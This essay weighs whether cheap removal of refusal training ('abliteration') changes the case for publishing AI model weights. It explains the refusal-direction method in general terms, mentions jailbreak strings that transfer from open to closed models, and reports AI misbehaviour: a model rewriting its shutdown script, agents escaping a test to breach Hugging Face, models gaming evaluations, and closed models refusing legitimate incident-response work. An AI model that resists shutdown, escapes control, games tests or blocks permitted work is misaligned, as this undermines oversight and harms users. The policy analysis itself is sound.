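# Does cheap removal of refusals change the case for releasing AI model weights?

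## What open weights are and why refusal training can be undone

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the program turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, run it on private machines and change it. Both kinds of developer train their models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Anyone with a copy of the weights can reverse that training, and since 2024 a method that acts on the model's internal activity has made this very cheap. Developers, governments and researchers disagree about whether this should change the case for publishing weights.

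### Weights, activations and the two stages of training

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer, and they differ with every request. In a pocket calculator, the weights would be the wiring and the activations would be the numbers passing through it. People who use a model through a chat window can't see either, but anyone with a copy of the weights can inspect and alter both.

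Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict text from a collection of trillions of word fragments, and in doing so learns facts, languages, programming and science. Post-training then turns this "base" model into an assistant, and includes refusal training. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe refusal training as fine-tuning the model (training it further, on a much smaller set of examples) on harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers also use human feedback, training the model to give the kinds of answers that people rate well. Xue and colleagues found that models learn to associate refusal with cues in the wording of the training requests. Some of those cues are harmless, so the models also refuse harmless requests.

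The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 contributing experts, lists seven levels of access to AI models. They range from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid programming interfaces, to models whose developer publishes the weights, training data and code together. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and closed at every level below that. People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has published, since most releases leave out the data and the training code. These matter to an organisation that wants to know where a model came from, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out, but people can run or alter the model without them.

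The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model then available and roughly equal to a leading closed model from December 2025. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

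### The safeguards that stay on the server

Refusal training is one of several protections on a closed model. Most of the others are on the developer's servers or in its customer records, not in the weights, so people who download the weights don't get them.

| Safeguard | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model itself declines harmful requests | Travels with the weights, but any holder can undo it |
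| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks harmful requests and answers | Work only where the person running the model chooses to run them |
| Account checks | The developer can ask who a customer is | Lost |
| Monitoring | The developer watches for misuse and bans offenders | Lost |
| Repairs | The developer updates the model for everyone at once | Users can ignore the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer cuts off access | Hosting sites can take copies down, but copies already downloaded keep working |

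Filters are the only safeguard outside the weights that a developer can also publish. OpenAI has released one, which its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes as a downloadable model that classifies content according to a policy the user supplies. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think such tools are well worth releasing because many honest businesses want them, but that anyone else can trivially switch them off.

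Outsiders rarely see how much the server-side layer changes a model's behaviour. In late 2026, Concordia AI evaluated a model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek with and without the provider's guardrails. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the guardrails and 12 percent with them. These figures measure misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by a person, so they do not carry over directly to misuse, but the guardrails are part of the server-side layer, which people who download the weights never receive.

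Closed and open-weight models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later and that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that if attackers retrain that model for harm, the company can neither add protections nor revoke access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its most advanced models from all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company complied by shutting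 both models off for every customer. A developer that had published the weights could have done almost nothing to carry out the same order.

### The 2024 finding

That leaves refusal training as the only safeguard in the table that a download always includes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for its effect in the model's activations. At any moment these activations form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is one way the point can move. Earlier researchers had found directions that track whether a statement is true, or whether a passage sounds cheerful or gloomy. Arditi and colleagues found one that tracks refusal.

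"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights, whose makers had used two approaches to safety training. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed a single direction from each model's internal activations, most of the refusals stopped, with little damage to the models' other abilities. Strengthening the direction made models refuse ordinary requests, and one of them, asked how yoga benefits the body, replied that the information could be dangerous. Because removing the direction reduces refusals and strengthening it produces them, the direction appears to cause refusal rather than merely accompany it.

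The results varied across models. On a second set of 159 harmful tasks, altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models complied in 75 to 84 percent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 percent for the unaltered versions. Meta's older Llama 2 models, once altered, complied in 4 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test conditions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a shared core with further components for particular subjects and styles, which complicates the single-direction account. Removing the safety-related direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, the only ones at issue in the debate over weights, but left in place a third to a half of refusals to incomplete or impossible requests.

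People now call this kind of removal "abliteration". Open models were already exposed before 2024, since several groups had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning could remove refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, summarises that research as finding that a small number of harmful examples can produce a disproportionate jump in compliance, and that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally weaken refusals. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Abliteration is cheaper because it needs no retraining and no harmful answers to train on. Arditi and colleagues wrote that their results showed "how defenseless current open-source chat models are". They also thought that a successful attack on the chat assistants of that time would have modest consequences, a judgement about models that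 are now more than two years old.

### Willingness and knowledge

Such a small intervention can cancel an expensive piece of training most likely because refusal training never changed the model very much. It changes how likely the model is to answer a request but leaves most of what the model learned in pre-training intact.

The most direct evidence comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their post-trained versions, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers used short statements that were plainly true or false, such as a sentence placing Seattle in France. They copied activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded when the model's verdict flipped, which let them map where the model stores a fact. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base Llama model and its assistant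 version correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction that tracks truth also barely changed, but the refusal direction differed between the base model and the assistant. This is what one would expect if post-training had changed the refusal direction and left the stored facts alone.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) draws on earlier research to describe safety training in current models as shallow, because almost all the differences between a safety-trained model and its base model are in the first few word fragments of an answer, where a refusal would begin. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study in which as few as 5 percent of a model's neurons accounted for over 90 percent of the causal effect on safety behaviour. Safety behaviour this concentrated is easy to remove without disturbing the rest of the model.

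Du and colleagues' evidence is limited to models of at most 9 billion weights and to facts such as which country a city is in, which are far from the practical know-how that a laboratory procedure requires. They also found that post-training adds some new representations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, accepts that post-training alters refusal more readily than knowledge in the models tested, but warns that nobody has shown this for models in general, or shown that post-training affects only style. The debate over releasing weights, though, depends only on the weaker claim that hazardous knowledge remains in the weights after refusal training. If it does, a release distributes that knowledge along with the refusals, and a user who removes the refusals can use it.

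Training a model to refuse more reliably is therefore a different project from limiting what it knows. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue for this separation in *Position*. They say that hard limits on a model's behaviour, meant to hold even against people trying to get around them, should be a separate goal from alignment, which fits the model's behaviour to preferences and context. Casper and colleagues add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. That is one reason some developers try to keep hazardous material out of pre-training, an approach that has had both successes and failures.

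### Two questions about release

Disputes over release use two measures, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Researchers estimate it by comparing how well one group of people does with the model and another does with a baseline, such as the internet without AI. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

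Some invented figures show how the two can differ. Suppose that 10 novices in 100 can complete some harmful task with a search engine, 14 with last year's best open-weight model and 15 with a new one. Compared with the search engine, the new model provides an uplift of five novices in 100. Its release adds only one, because last year's model is already on people's disks. The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline, and a developer that compares its model with the last open release will nearly always find a small increase. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series can look acceptable on its own while the series adds up to a large increase in total risk.

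These measures help separate two questions that public argument tends to conflate. One is whether refusals protect an open-weight model. They do not stop a determined user, and hardly anyone disputes this. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested how well the model's safeguards resisted manipulative prompts, then added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are. Refusals do offer some protection against casual users, many of whom, as Bengio and colleagues observe, lack both the skill and the incentive to remove them. That protection is limited, because a casual user can also download a copy from which someone else has removed the refusals.

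The other question is whether to release the model anyway, knowing that its refusals will be removed. Refusal rates cannot answer this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study in preparation for gpt-oss, faults earlier open-weight releases for estimating harm by how often the model refused unsafe prompts, which describes the model before an attacker alters it. Losing the refusals matters little if the altered model could not help anyone do serious damage, but if it could, even a perfect refusal score on the day of release would be no reason to publish the weights. At least one major open-weight developer, DeepSeek, now makes this decision separately. ChinaTechNews reports that under a policy the company published on 3 December 2026, a model cleared for its own servers still needs a second approval before its weights are released.

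## The case for continuing to release weights

People who want developers to keep publishing weights give two reasons. One is that cheap refusal removal changes little, because refusals never protected an open-weight model. The other is that open-weight models do more good than harm, even though anyone can remove their refusals. Neither reason depends on the other, so someone could agree that the 2024 finding changed nothing and still oppose release on the same grounds as in 2023, or think it made misuse noticeably easier and still judge the benefits to be larger.

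### Whether refusals ever protected an open model

Arditi and colleagues, who found the refusal direction, believed that their method "does not substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing weights, because people in the field already knew that fine-tuning could also remove refusals. In their paper's ethics statement, they reported that the method could remove refusals from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $5 of computing, and granted that this "marginally lowers the bar".

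That narrow claim compares a world with abliteration to one with only fine-tuning, and does not address whether releasing weights was a good idea in either. An opponent of release could agree with the whole statement, in which Arditi and colleagues went on to write that existing safeguards were "insufficient to prevent the misuse" of open models, and that the risk, perhaps low in 2024, could become significant in the near future.

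Getting from "nothing has changed" to "release is acceptable" takes an estimate of how much harm a model without refusals would add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to make one. The 25 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They took it as given that users can fine-tune away a model's safety training. Their framework for marginal risk has six steps:

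1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Give the evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Researchers had shown, for example, that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study fails to prove that open models increase the risk, but as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, it does not prove that the risk is small either.

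Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for security holes in software, because attackers had long had such tools, defenders could use the same models to find the holes first, and they knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Companies can enforce guardrails on closed image models, but users of open ones get around them easily. Once somebody shares a model adapted to make such images, people with no expertise can use it.

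The sexual-image case counts against the view that easy removal never matters, because much of the considerable risk came from how easily non-experts could use the models. The software case now looks dated. In making it, Kapoor and colleagues openly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. They also warned that their framework cannot settle a release decision by itself, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

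Five months later, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, reached a similar conclusion. It had asked for public comments on open weights and received 332. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised against restricting weights "at this time". NTIA found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later.

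NTIA's advice depended almost not at all on refusals. The agency wrote that attackers could remove safeguards by fine-tuning and then pass the altered model on. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks, included models with safeguards against such use. NTIA based its advice largely on its judgement that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. A cheaper way of removing refusals therefore doesn't change the advice, though a more capable model might.

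With these pieces in place, the argument that cheap removal changes little has four steps:

1. Before 2024, a determined person could already remove the refusals from an open-weight model.
2. A sound decision to release one therefore already assumed that attackers would have it without refusals.
3. A cheaper way to remove refusals does not change what the model can do once they are gone.
4. So cheaper removal gives no new reason to withhold weights.

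The first step is solid, given the fine-tuning results of 2023, and the third is close to true by definition. The second is the problem, because the decisions developers actually made may not have been sound. All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues removed refusals from had gone through safety training before release, and OpenAI's complaint about refusal rates suggests that some developers had relied on refusals. If a developer argued that release was safe because its model refused harmful requests, that argument was already bad on the day of release. Anyone who holds that refusals never counted therefore can't defend such a release on the grounds its developer gave.

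Another defence of those releases is that the models were too weak to add much harm, with or without refusals. NTIA's finding supports this for weapons, and it is probably right for most open models of 2023 and early 2024. But this defence doesn't justify releasing a strong model, and a developer who relies on it can't go on listing refusal training among the protections that make the next release acceptable.

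A third possibility is that refusals gave some protection because they held back casual users. If so, the second step is partly false, because a method that costs a few dollars does remove a protection. How much that matters depends on how many would-be misusers the old cost was deterring. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that cheap removal made safe models unsafe in 2024 than against the claim that it let more people misuse them.

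The danger of comparing each release only with the last one arises here too. NTIA wrote that having equally unsafe systems already in circulation does not make it wise to distribute another. It proposed setting indicators and thresholds for each kind of risk and reconsidering restrictions when a model crosses a threshold. This is a reasonable reply, but it shifts the whole question from refusals to capability, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

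### Research, privacy and cost

The claim that open weights do more good than harm got its most prominent backing in July 2026. US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after Beijing-based Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models. On 24 July the chipmaker Nvidia published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft's updated copy, under the same title (2026), had more than 270 by 3 August, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

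The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, give customers control over their data, and help defenders against cyberattacks. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because a developer loses control of the weights on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still argue that governments should not prohibit open weights. They do not discuss refusals or name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to publish.

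Many of them also stand to gain. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, that companies such as Replit build products on models made by others, and that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to assess each claim separately, though they don't make any of the claims false.

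The benefit to research is the easiest to document, partly because the study of refusals is an example of it. Without open weights, Arditi and colleagues could not have run their experiments, and outsiders might not know how fragile refusal training is. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes experiments that used them impossible to repeat, and that safety measures rule out some studies. For example, one group needed models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Weights alone are not enough for some research, such as tracing a model's bias to its source, which also requires the training data.

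Critics reply that society can have many of the benefits of open release without publishing weights to everyone. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considers other ways to pursue the aims of open release, and NTIA mentions one, giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the public. This looks like a fair substitute for studying a single dangerous model. It is a worse one for the many small projects that no developer will take the time to vet, and it lets the developer choose its own examiners and end their access.

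The privacy and cost benefits are even less controversial. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to anyone, which matters to hospitals and banks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds speed and reliability. A search-and-rescue drone, for example, needs fast responses and has to keep working when its connection drops. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging American lawmakers to preserve access to open models, citing lower costs across industry sectors (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

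Even Anthropic grants most of this. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in a post for Anthropic, calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denying that the company had ever advocated a ban. The real objection is to releasing models that do have dangerous capabilities. A hospital that summarises patient records needs weights it can run privately, but it doesn't need the most capable model and has no obvious use for one without refusals. Benefits like these justify having open models in general, but do little to justify releasing a particular model that could help someone make a weapon.

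Supporters can answer that nobody knows in advance which uses will need the strongest models, and that a limit on capability would hold back every honest user to stop a few dishonest ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that withholding a model means forgoing the benefits of its release, but their framework leaves those benefits out. The supporters' answer still requires someone to compare the benefits lost by withholding a given model with the harm from releasing it, and the letter's signatories do not make that comparison.

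### Who decides what a model may do

For some supporters, the main benefit of open weights is control. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. In an interview for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he objected that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Kapoor and colleagues make a milder version of this argument. People increasingly get their information through closed models, whose developers alone decide how they may behave. Developers who build on open weights can decide differently. On this view, refusal removal is part of the benefit because it lets users overrule the company that trained the model.

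Brookings is more worried that if a handful of closed providers dominate, they may capture their regulators and end up with rules that keep newcomers out. The White House adviser David Sacks went further in July 2026, when he called the leading closed developers a "duopoly" that wants the government to eliminate its open competition, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The best objection is that weights are only one source of power in AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei told critics that the computing needed to train and serve powerful models does tend to concentrate economic power, and that open models solve only part of this because they need computing too. Amodei runs a closed developer, but NTIA, which has no such interest, had already reached much the same conclusion. It noted that Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had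 hundreds. NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change competition among developers of the most advanced models and could even make the market look more competitive than it was. A large company might also publish a model to make its own technology the standard and drive out rivals.

Supporters can concede all of that and still make the narrower argument that open models let firms build competing products without the expense of training a model, and that no company or government can cut off their access. When Anthropic shut off two models under the US order of June 2026, its customers had no copy to fall back on. People who hold the weights have this protection because released weights can't be recalled. That also makes a mistaken release permanent, so it is hard to see how anyone could keep the protection while making mistakes reversible.

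Weidmann's version of the argument needs much more than this. Closed models are still ahead, and the largest organisations have far more hardware to run any model, so publishing weights reduces the advantage of the powerful but doesn't end it. Weidmann also told NPR that AI models are "tools", comparable to a search engine. One reason to doubt the comparison is that a model can encourage its user, while a search engine only returns pages. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher who has demonstrated models with their refusals removed to members of Congress, told NPR that some abliterated models responded to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, and he worried about the effect on an isolated person.

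### Defenders and attackers

The most concrete evidence for the benefits of open models comes from a security incident at Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. In July 2026 AI agents broke into part of its systems and took several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events using leading closed models, through the paid interfaces that businesses use. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging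 Face later named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

Brookings uses the episode to answer the complaint that open models lack the guardrails of closed ones. It calls this "a fair critique" but replies that guardrails can also cause security problems when they stop people from finding and fixing holes. Hugging Face drew a more modest lesson, advising defenders to choose and vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

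The episode also supports releasing open models more than it supports removing their refusals. Hugging Face does not report removing GLM-5.2's refusals, so an open model with its safety training intact may have been enough. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the attack came from OpenAI's own models, not from an open one, and that they had escaped from a cybersecurity test in which the company had turned off their safeguards.

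Closed developers could respond by giving verified defenders access to models with looser guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for some security firms and researchers. SANS, a company that trains security staff, thinks this comes too late in an emergency: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Even with vetted access, the victim of a break-in would still have to send confidential logs to another company. Sacks instead concluded from the breach that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. If they did, one of the better arguments for open weights would be somewhat weaker.

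Attackers can use the same models. Uren opposes a ban on foreign open models and gives American companies three reasons to use them: they are cheaper, they run on the company's own hardware and they have proved capable at security work. But Uren also expects that open models will soon be able to carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face, and that someone will remove the safeguards from each new release. The two main reasons for continued release begin to conflict here. If cheap removal matters to defenders because it gives many more of them a model that will do the work, it probably matters to attackers too, and it becomes harder to argue that cheap removal changed little.

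The letter's signatories believe that broad access favours defence. They write that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses, whereas a few closed models are "single points of failure" that can break in ways outsiders can't detect. Open-source software is a good precedent, since a defender who finds a hole can publish a repair within days. Amodei doubts that the precedent carries over to every field, and gives biology as the example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites the American programme to develop Covid vaccines as evidence of how long a defence takes.

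NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues argue that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. An attacker still has to produce the pathogen, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment, and governments can put defences at that stage. This is a good argument against restricting models that only repeat what is in textbooks, but it is weak if a model could guide a novice through the laboratory work. How well it applies to current models depends on the evidence about how much they help attackers.

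Amodei and the signatories also disagree about when evidence should come. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm is workable for a closed model because its developer can withdraw it, but a release of open weights can't be undone. NTIA recognized this problem in 2024 and suggested watching the leading closed models, since open ones were likely to match their abilities within months or years. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". By AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, the interval is now only a few months.

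## The case for withholding models that are unsafe without refusals

People who want developers to withhold some models start from two facts that hardly anyone disputes: nobody can recall published weights, and almost anyone can get a copy without the refusals. They conclude that a developer should judge a release as if the model had no refusals, and keep the weights private if that model would make some grave harm much easier to commit.

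Cheap removal strengthens only one part of this argument, the claim that almost anyone can get the model without refusals. A release is permanent however much it costs to remove refusals, and whether a particular model is dangerous depends on what it has learned. Fine-tuning experiments had largely established the claim about access before 2024, and abliteration mostly made it harder to deny.

### Why a mistake is permanent

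Seger and colleagues made this argument in 2023, a year before the refusal direction was known. They wrote that open release has no "undo" function, and that malicious users have every reason to refuse a safer update. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that a developer who withholds a model's weights by mistake can publish them later, but can't reverse a mistaken release. Waiting therefore keeps both choices available.

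Because a release is permanent, the model's refusals also have to withstand methods invented later. Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and Arditi and colleagues described abliteration the following year. Meta could not have tested the model against it before release, or added a defence to copies already downloaded. A model's skill can also increase after release, since people can fine-tune old weights with better methods or connect them to better tools.

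Releasing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Permanence alone doesn't justify withholding a model, since releases of harmless models are permanent too. The expected harm prevented must also exceed the benefits lost by waiting. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer can spend six months testing a model before release, that the model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and that the tests would catch a dangerous model half the time. The delay then has a 1 percent chance of preventing the harm. Ignoring false alarms, it is worth six months of lost benefits only if the harm would be more than 600 times one month's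 benefits, or fifty years' worth. A pandemic would be that harmful, but a moderate increase in fraud probably wouldn't.

This is why most people who make the argument limit it to extreme harms. Some supporters of open weights accept it in that form. In *Responsibility follows control*, the founder of the web publishing software Drupal, who is "firmly in the open-weights camp", calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release. He would let governments block releases that threaten mass casualties or comparable damage to society.

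The calculation also leaves out competitors. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in the second month, the remaining four months of delay prevent very little.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

A company that publishes weights now supports the rule of judging a model as if it had no refusals. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2. They would assess a closed model as it runs on its developer's servers, with its safeguards working, but would assess an open model on what a well-resourced outsider could make it do by fine-tuning it.

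That is stricter than ignoring refusals, because malicious fine-tuning can add skills as well as remove refusals. Seger and colleagues note that adding skills is harder, since it takes suitable data, computing power and expertise. But the risk isn't limited to expert teams, Tse and colleagues argue, because ordinary users can download what such a team publishes. They accept that the largest models take substantial computing power to run, so for now the risk of misuse of those models lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

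The rule changes which tests are worth running. A developer could try to remove its own model's refusals before release and publish the result. That disclosure would be useful and would make it awkward to keep citing refusal rates as a protection, but for most current models the result is easy to predict. Testing how much the altered model can help someone do harm is more informative, and Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case tests necessary before any open release. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, refusal rates will become more misleading over time.

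Some critics say that safety reviews of open models are pointless because attackers will use a version that the reviewers never tested. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can strip safety features from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave the features out. He is right, but his argument supports training models to refuse, not trusting a test of the refusals. Testers can answer the critics better by removing the refusals themselves and testing the resulting model.

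Some proposals for testing don't cover models whose refusals have been removed. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay on Chinese models, proposes American standards that cover manipulative prompts, hidden backdoors, instructions planted in documents that the model reads, and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Such tests would help a company decide whether it can safely use a model. But they reveal little about what a criminal could do with a copy without refusals, so a model could pass all of them and still be too dangerous to publish.

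### Bans, thresholds and duties to test

Public debate often confuses three policies. A ban forbids a whole category of models, such as all open weights or all Chinese models, regardless of what they can do. A capability threshold forbids publishing the weights of models that can do certain dangerous things. A testing duty requires someone to find out what a model can do, but doesn't by itself forbid anything.

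In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei rejects the ban and supports the testing duty. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and he thinks whether the weights are open makes no difference to that danger. His second concern is misuse, which he argues that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wants tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He writes that whether open models add risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

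The post names no result that would count as failing. MacCarthy argues that reviews have no force unless the government also bans models that fail them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that any model, American or Chinese, be sold in the United States only after passing tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could also withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. Withdrawal would cut off access to a closed model, but for an open one, regulators could only stop cloud companies and other businesses from offering it. The first test of an open model therefore has to catch nearly everything. It also has to happen before publication, because a foreign developer could publish the weights first and apply for market access afterwards, when testing can no longer prevent their release.

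Support for tests is broader than the fight over the industry letter suggests. OpenAI signed the letter, but in September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory capability-based rules that would require models to pass evaluations before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026).

There is less agreement about the threshold for withholding a model. Seger and colleagues treated withholding as an exception. They expected some future models to be too risky to open "at least initially", but thought these might become safe to release as society's defences improved. They wanted governments to use liability, licensing or fines to make developers withhold such models if they did not do so voluntarily.

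In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. They would allow a model to be open "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They expect most models to meet this standard, and would let vetted researchers use some that don't. They also accept that some models may never be safe enough for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

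Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers publish green models in full, after checking that the risk is acceptable even if outsiders strip the safeguards or retrain the model. They restrict or stage the release of yellow models and suspend the release of red ones. Because open models lack server-side safeguards, the threshold for dangerous capability is lower for them than for closed models.

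Anthropic has since set out its own threshold in a confidential draft proposal to Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would have the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Whether anyone can measure the danger

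All of these thresholds need measurements that may not exist. Tse and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established standards start from an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI developers mostly use capability levels as a substitute. A high score on a virology exam shows that a model knows virology, but estimating deaths from that score takes several more assumptions. Anthropic's draft instead specifies deaths and dollars, which no test before release can measure, so someone would have to forecast them from test scores.

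The tests are also unreliable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 while still unsure whether the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. This is worse for open weights, because outsiders have years to bring out an ability that testers failed to find in weeks.

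One reply is that governments can already test models quickly. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, gives a first-hand account of CAISI testing the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. In July 2026, American and British officials published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within days. Moonshot had announced that model on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, which left 11 days for tests before the weights were irreversibly released. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* also estimates that regular evaluations at CAISI would cost $60 million a year, which is affordable. However, Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests, which only put questions to a model and read its answers, set a lower bound on its worst behaviour. A quick test of this kind can therefore reveal dangers without establishing that a model is safe.

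Another reply is that uncertainty is a reason for caution when a step can't be undone. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stricter protections that the higher threshold required, before it knew whether the model had crossed that threshold. A developer of open weights has no server-side protections to tighten, so the equivalent precaution is to delay the release.

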